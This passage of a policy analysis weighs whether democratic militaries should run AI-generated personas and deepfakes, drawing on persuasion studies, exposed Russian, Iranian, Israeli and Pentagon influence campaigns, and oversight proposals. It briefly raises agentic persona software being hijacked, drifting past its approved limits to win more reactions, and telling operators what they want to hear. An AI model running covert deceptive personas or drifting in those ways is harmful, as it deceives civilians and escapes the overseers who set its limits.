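Politology is a successor to the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) cites leaked documents suggesting that Russia's foreign intelligence service has taken over Politology. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology ran Dark Clark.

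None of the operators in the table is a confirmed military unit. This is consistent with China's use of contractors: the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how the state has built for-profit firms into its censorship, surveillance and propaganda. But AI companies mostly catch users of their own products, and OpenAI says China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. An army that did the same would rarely appear in an American company's threat report, so the lack of confirmed military units is only weak evidence that Chinese and Russian forces don't run such operations.

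Marcellino is right that rivals are running such campaigns and that China has built systems to run them at scale, but that doesn't mean a military command should be the one to respond. The nearest American counterpart to a front run by Russian foreign intelligence would be a CIA covert action, which needs a presidential finding.

### Can these campaigns change minds?

A campaign has to produce a persuasive message, get it in front of people, and change what they do. AI has made the most progress on the message. In 2024 a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, quoted by The Intercept, found that language models could write text "nearly as persuasive" to Americans as real foreign propaganda. Newer models can write much more persuasive text.

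*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems shifted it by about 13 points more.

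The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, but the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and cut its messages from about 294 words to about 51. Replies on social media are usually short too, so an AI persona confined to them might argue only about as well as a champion debater. That would still be very useful to a military, which can run thousands of copies of a program but can't hire that many champion debaters.

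*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader converse with the AI, was much more persuasive than a single generic message. If that holds abroad, the detailed profiles that GoLaxy compiles and SOCOM wants may be more useful for finding and watching people than for convincing them.

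Reaching an audience is harder. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish "receiving" a message from "accepting" it. Persuasion experiments largely ensure that people receive the message, because they recruit participants. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes US trials in which a six-minute chat moved voters' preferences by nearly four points out of 100. David Rand, who researches chatbot persuasion, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that people first have to engage with the chatbot, which he considers a high bar.

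An Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed alongside Dark Clark shows how much the route to the audience matters. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles under seven invented bylines and placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, although the same people used the same AI for both. Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. SOCOM's idea of software that answers posts at high speed is more like the comments than the articles.

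AI did help the Iranians get published. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that it gave them authentic-sounding language that they would have struggled to produce a few years ago. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) points to a similar gain at a Russian-linked website, which published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted generative AI. Readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Saving labour this way is useful to a propagandist, but these findings don't show that the site changed its visitors' politics.

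A hidden persona would also work under different conditions from the chatbots in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues had each participant discuss one policy with a chatbot, while a persona in a discussion group has to wait for an opening or raise the subject itself. But unlike a single chatbot, several personas can create the impression of a crowd.

Researchers have had trouble testing covert personas on unsuspecting people, for ethical reasons. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics of AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers secretly ran on a Reddit debating forum. The experiment ended early amid criticism of its ethics. Even if it had been completed, its results would have been hard to generalise, because people come to that forum to have their views challenged.

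There is even less evidence about behaviour. In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so a chatbot can change more than survey answers. But giving to a well-known charity during a conversation is very different from abandoning an armed group or voting against a Chinese port. The schools in Peru did change their behaviour, because they thought an education authority had instructed them to. The operators exploited obedience to a trusted institution, and an AI persona, however persuasive, would not produce quite the same effect.

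These campaigns can change some opinions, most clearly when people are willing to have a long conversation. It is much less certain that thousands of fake accounts can change a foreign public's opinions.

### Do Russian and Chinese fakes call for American ones?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the idea that these systems would only counter an adversary. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin". She is right about the software. A program that can find and answer a Chinese persona can do the same to a genuine local critic, and SOCOM's 2025 request covered both.

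Khlaaf's objection doesn't settle whether the military needs AI. Analysts could use it to detect coordinated accounts, translate posts and draft quick corrections without inventing fake people. Marcellino's claim about "AI at-scale responses" would be just as true if every response were labelled as American. Clarke also started with analysis, wanting AI to help understand "how the population is thinking". Both men make a reasonable case for AI in information work, but neither explains in these remarks why the speakers have to be fake. Benson and Goldstein, who did the most to publicise GoLaxy, called for what they described as a defensive response, based on mapping and countering foreign AI propaganda.

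Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who used to advise the Pentagon's policy office, doubts that the tools would work well. In 2025 he said that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". That now looks wrong about how well AI argues, but he was also worried about operators who know little about a country and rely on a model that produces what they want to hear, a problem that better prose does not fix. SOCOM's proposed simulations of entire societies could make it worse, because planners might test a campaign on simulated citizens that reproduce the model's errors. Khlaaf also warns that outsiders can hijack agentic systems and make them produce material that the command never intended.

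The alternatives have weaknesses too. Exposure is often slow. The Iranian bylines ran from July 2025 to October 2026 before OpenAI named the operation. Middle East Monitor, one of the outlets that published them, has since taken down the author pages. Warnings can work earlier, because a government could give them to everyone before identifying any particular campaign. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) covers two studies with 3,208 people, in which a short notice that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may give one-sided information made people harder to sway.

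Removing accounts is faster but rarely final. OpenAI exposed Stop News in 2024 and banned more of the operation's accounts a year later. The Chinese operators who planned for Facebook wanted backup accounts so they could continue after a removal. Removing accounts also does nothing about articles in genuine newspapers, where the most successful operations have placed their material. Many American personas wouldn't remove those articles either, and would only add more fake voices to the argument around them.

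Openly attributed messages may be less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before a conversation, that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its exact instructions. The card weakened persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated two points or more on each, while a simpler label had only a small effect. An advocate of covert personas could fairly cite this as a reason to hide the sponsor, though few government messages would come with their full instructions attached. Open campaigns also have plenty of ways to find an audience, since paid advertising brought the 2026 American news sites far more views than fake locals had brought the 2022 network.

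For some falsehoods, only an open reply is useful. When fake audio spread a warning that La Paz was about to lose its water, people needed to hear from the authorities responsible for the supply. Posts from a thousand invented residents would have given nobody a good reason to believe that the water would stay on. AI could have helped the Bolivian government find the recording and publish its denial sooner.

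The better argument for hiding sponsorship is that some people would dismiss anything with an American label, or their government might punish them for reading it. A local persona could in principle reach them, but so might an independent local journalist or an exile broadcaster. In 2019 a Pentagon special operations official suggested that the military amplify non-governmental organisations and individual citizens who expose its competitors' activities. Advocates would need to show that personas persuade this audience when those real speakers cannot, and none of these experiments tested that.

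## The case against: credibility, hypocrisy and harm to democracies

Critics argue that even if personas and deepfakes sometimes work, a democracy loses more than it gains when its military uses them, because it depends on people believing what its government tells them. Daniel Byman, who teaches security studies at Georgetown University, has made much of this case with colleagues.

### Credibility and the vaccine campaign

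Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, expect the public to find out about most government deepfakes eventually. Fact-checkers may spot a fake, better software may detect it years later, or the agency that made it may leak the story out of pride. People then have a reason to doubt the government's true statements, even on unrelated subjects such as vaccines. A foreign dictator confronted with genuine footage of an atrocity can also call it another American fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

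A fake can even discredit the truth it was meant to illustrate. *Government Use Of Deepfakes* (Byman, 2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses a synthetic picture of a mass grave in a country where the killing is real but nobody can safely film it. Some of the experts interviewed for the report would accept using such a picture. But people who learn that the picture is fake may decide that the graves are fake too.

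The Pentagon's covert campaign against Chinese vaccines is a good test of the argument, although Reuters did not report that it used generative AI. The campaign ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021, according to the Reuters investigation published by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). In the Philippines, operators posed as locals on at least 300 X accounts, nearly all created in summer 2020, and used the Tagalog slogan #Chinaangvirus ("China is the virus"). In a typical post, they wrote that Covid and the vaccine both came from China, so readers should trust neither. In another, they called Chinese masks and protective equipment fake.

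CENTCOM ran its own version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, playing on fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, the main manufacturer involved, said its vaccine contained no pork products. X's internal investigation traced more than 150 fake accounts to CENTCOM and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. This is stronger evidence of who was responsible than outside researchers had when Twitter and Meta removed the pro-American network in 2022.

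General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special forces in the Pacific, had pressed Washington for the campaign. At least six senior State Department officials objected, and one later told Reuters that the United States was "stooping lower than the Chinese". Their objections might once have stopped the campaign, but in 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, had signed a secret order letting commanders bypass diplomats when running psychological operations against China and Russia. Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* says the defence secretary signed off on the campaign itself, but Reuters reported only that Esper's order paved the way for it.

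Facebook warned the Pentagon in summer 2020 that Facebook staff had easily identified the accounts. The military promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda but kept doing so. The Biden White House ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts about Covid continued into the summer.

Nobody measured whether the campaign reduced vaccination. The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died as a result. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but there were other reasons for the low rate. Sinovac's vaccine had been available for only about three months, a controversy over a dengue vaccine had made many Filipinos wary of vaccination, and many already distrusted China. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters,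 told Democracy Now! that the effect was impossible to measure, but that distrust was "incredibly harmful" when no other vaccine was available.

The Pentagon partly admitted to the campaign. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes an unpublished document of 25 June 2024 in which the Pentagon told the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy, had stopped doing so in August 2021 and had made "some missteps". Pentagon spokesman Pete Nguyen acknowledged distributing material about Sinovac on social media, but said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the "troubling" posts Reuters quoted. He would not say whether contractors were responsible. Imee Marcos, who led a Philippine Senate inquiry, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical".

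The case confirms that exposure is a serious risk, though the full story took three years to come out. Former military officials helped Reuters identify the accounts, and more convincing AI-generated faces would not have prevented that. Nobody seems to have measured whether Filipinos now trust the United States less, so the case doesn't show how much credibility it lost. Pakistan offers better evidence of lasting harm. The CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme there as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. When this came out, people turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked health workers, and the backlash contributed to polio's return.

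The best reply to the credibility argument is that the public knows only about the fakes that were exposed. Nobody can count the others, so the claim that fakes usually come to light is partly a guess. The Pentagon's own audit found that its main contractor, General Dynamics IT, did too little to hide where the accounts came from. The company still won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to keep providing clandestine influence services.

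This reply is fairly persuasive for a single deception in an emergency, where the benefit may outweigh the harm of a leak years later. It is much weaker for a campaign that needs contractors and hundreds of accounts and runs for a year on platforms whose staff are looking for it. A senior officer told Reuters, in a report carried by TimesLIVE, that because Washington had shared so few vaccines, "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's". Donating vaccines would have served the same purpose without secrecy.

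### Using what you condemn

Critics also say that when a state uses fake personas, it makes it easier for others to do the same and has more difficulty condemning them. In June 2024, the month of the Reuters investigation, news reports said that a close US ally had aimed such a campaign at Americans.

*Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs allocated about $2 million to the campaign and hired Stoic, a Tel Aviv political marketing firm. The ministry is a civilian body, so this was not a military operation. Starting in October 2023, hundreds of fake accounts posed as American students, concerned citizens and constituents. They urged more than a dozen members of Congress in particular, many of them Black Democrats, to keep funding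 Israel's military.

Stoic's staff wrote many of the posts with ChatGPT. They also used it to invent personas based on age, gender and location, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024). The work was sloppy. Accounts with the same AI-generated face sometimes replied to the same post, and one persona answered a congressman's message about fire safety with a comment about Hamas.

FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog, counted more than 40,000 followers for the campaign across three platforms, but Meta thought many might be bots. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley et al., 2024), Meta's account of the takedown, lists about 500 followers for the campaign's Facebook pages and about 2,000 for its Instagram accounts. Real users often called the campaign's comments propaganda. OpenAI rated the operation 2 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale.

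The ministry denied any connection with Stoic and called the newspaper's claims "baseless", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers*. Meta and OpenAI traced the accounts to the firm but did not name the ministry. The evidence that the ministry paid comes from the New York Times, which had documents and confirmation from four current and former ministry members. The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media watchdog, later reported that the ministry had refused to give information about most of its influence operations and denied some of the findings about them.

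Israel continued its influence campaigns after earlier ones were exposed. By April 2026 it had paid $9 million to the firm of Brad Parscale, a former Trump adviser, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) describes a larger effort to reach American voters, partly through AI-generated text messages. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) covers an Israel-backed institute that published at that pace so that chatbots would cite its work. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose from 53% to 60% in a year. Events in the region also affect that figure, so it doesn't measure the campaigns' effect, but it gives no sign that they worked.

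This shows that allies will use personas on each other's citizens and that Washington is badly placed to object, though it doesn't show that Israel was copying the United States. States can also easily exempt themselves from their own rules. The State Comptroller of Israel's *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026) defines foreign influence as illegitimate action that aims to harm a state covertly. Stoic's client could have claimed to fall outside that definition by saying that it meant the United States no harm, and the Pentagon could have told Manila the same about the Philippines.

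Defenders of military deception answer that it is ancient. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) note that Octavian used poems and coins to portray Mark Antony as a philandering drunk. During the Cold War, US intelligence forged letters from East Germany's trade ministry telling customers around the world that it could no longer take their orders. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening.

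Hypocrisy alone doesn't show that an act is wrong. If some American personas are justified, the mistake may have been condemning Russia's so broadly. But the radio call deceived enemy soldiers in a war, while the vaccine posts deceived civilians in an allied country at peace. Tramazzo's line between armed conflict and peacetime competition separates the two cases well. American restraint probably wouldn't change what Russia and China do. It might influence friendly governments that are still deciding whether to use personas, though the Israeli case doesn't test that.

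### Spillover and escalation

A government's lies to foreigners can also reach its own citizens. A retired US officer interviewed for the CSIS report said of releasing a deepfake to one chosen audience, "You can't control it." Language barriers used to offer some protection, but subtitles and automatic translation have weakened them. Byman and colleagues, in their 2024 article, imagine a deepfake that invents the persecution of a minority in order to discredit a dictator. Members of that minority in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby Congress about persecution their own government had made up. Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign targeted Americans, but some may still have seen it.

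More dangerously, a fake could help to start or widen a war. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that a special operations leader gave this warning in August 2026. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the article, *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), identifies him as Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of SOCOM. He said that deepfakes could make any data suspect and that his headquarters had encountered AI hoaxes.

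Bradley was talking about threats to American forces, but his command has also asked industry for deepfakes. A Chinese or Russian commander who received a forged order would face the same uncertainty. A government that believed the fake might bring an invasion forward or purge its officers. One expert in the CSIS report expected Beijing to blame Washington even if a private American company made a deepfake of Xi Jinping.

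Advocates can reply that narrow targeting and oversight would contain these risks, but a small audience reduces only the spillover to the public. In one CSIS example, an intelligence agency fabricates a treasonous conversation between two senior Russian security officials and leaks it only to Vladimir Putin. Few members of the public would see it, but the risk of escalation may even grow because the person being deceived commands a nuclear arsenal.

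Oversight works only if the people who object can stop the operation. The diplomats who warned against the vaccine campaign were overruled. By 2024, a senior defence official said, the Pentagon had rescinded parts of Esper's order, required commanders to work closely with US diplomats in the country concerned, and restricted messaging aimed at broad populations. Those rules would have given the diplomats a better chance of stopping the campaign, but they are internal, and a later defence secretary could loosen them with another secret order.

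### Who should decide, and by what test

Byman and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2023, reject deepfakes in public information campaigns even when an adversary is already using them. They argue that "fighting fire with fire will burn democratic societies far more", because those societies depend on an informed public. Byman and colleagues are more open to deceiving particular targets in a conflict, for example with a deepfake of a Russian general ordering troops away from a besieged Ukrainian city so that aid could get in.

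One proposal for high-value targets is a Deepfakes Equities Process, modelled on the way the US government handles newly discovered software flaws. Officials compare the value of exploiting a flaw against an adversary with the danger of leaving everyone else exposed to it, then decide whether to tell the manufacturer. A similar group of officials would weigh what a deepfake could achieve against the damage to public trust.

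The CSIS report develops this into a proposed commission chaired by a senior director of the National Security Council. The Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Justice departments and the national intelligence director's office would each send a member, and someone from civil society with a security clearance might join them. The commission would presume against use, and the president would have to approve any exception. In an ongoing conflict, the president could delegate that power to the defence secretary or another senior official.

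The six experts interviewed for the report were less strict than the Brookings paper on some points. Two accepted using deepfakes to respond to an adversary's deepfakes. All but one liked the idea of a company planting flawed designs for thieves to steal, because it would deceive only people who had already broken the law. All six opposed using deepfakes to influence a government's own population.

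Byman lists seven factors for the commission to consider. The table applies them to a forged order shown to a few enemy officers just before an invasion, and to thousands of personas addressing the public of a friendly country.

| Factor | Forged order | Thousands of personas |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Might delay one unit; unlikely to stop the war | Doubtful, given the weak response to the 2022 network |
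| Audience | A few officers, if it doesn't leak | Potentially the whole country, and Americans too |
| Harms | Could provoke an earlier attack or a purge | Could distort civilians' decisions about health or voting |
| Law | Unsettled, because the war has not begun | Often lawful if authorised; riskier near an election |
| Target | A real commander, who can deny it | Nobody real |
| Goal | Preventing imminent deaths | Winning favour or discrediting a rival |
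| Traceability | High once the commander denies it, though proof may take longer | High, with many accounts, platforms and contractors |

The forged order is a hard case that a president might reasonably approve if nothing else could delay the attack. The personas do badly on almost every factor except the law and the target. The target factor is misleading for personas because it measures how prominent the person in the fake is. That makes sense for a video of a president, but a persona depicts no real person, so it passes automatically. A commission reviewing personas would also need to ask how far they would mislead people about what their neighbours think.

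Case-by-case review suits a forged order because officials can watch the finished video before they decide. It also suits a software flaw, which stays the same while a committee debates it. It suits agentic systems badly because they answer strangers in real time and produce new material with every reply. The commission would have to judge the harm without knowing exactly what the personas would say.

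The commission could instead approve the system and set its audience, permitted subjects, forbidden claims and the date its permission expires. Byman similarly suggests that some categories of use might eventually be approved in advance. The vaccine campaign shows how easily an operation can drift within such limits. It first aimed to tell Southeast Asians where Covid had come from and to encourage scepticism about vaccines still in trials, but it ended up circulating pictures of pigs and syringes. People made that change over several months, and the Pentagon's review found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. Software that adjusted its messages to get more reactions could make a similar change in an afternoon.

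Software would be easier to audit and stop than human operators because it could log every message and shut down at once. The vaccine campaign's operators kept posting for months after the White House told them to stop. Reviewers from outside the command could sample the logs each day and suspend any persona that broke the rules, but they would find many of the bad messages only after people had read them.
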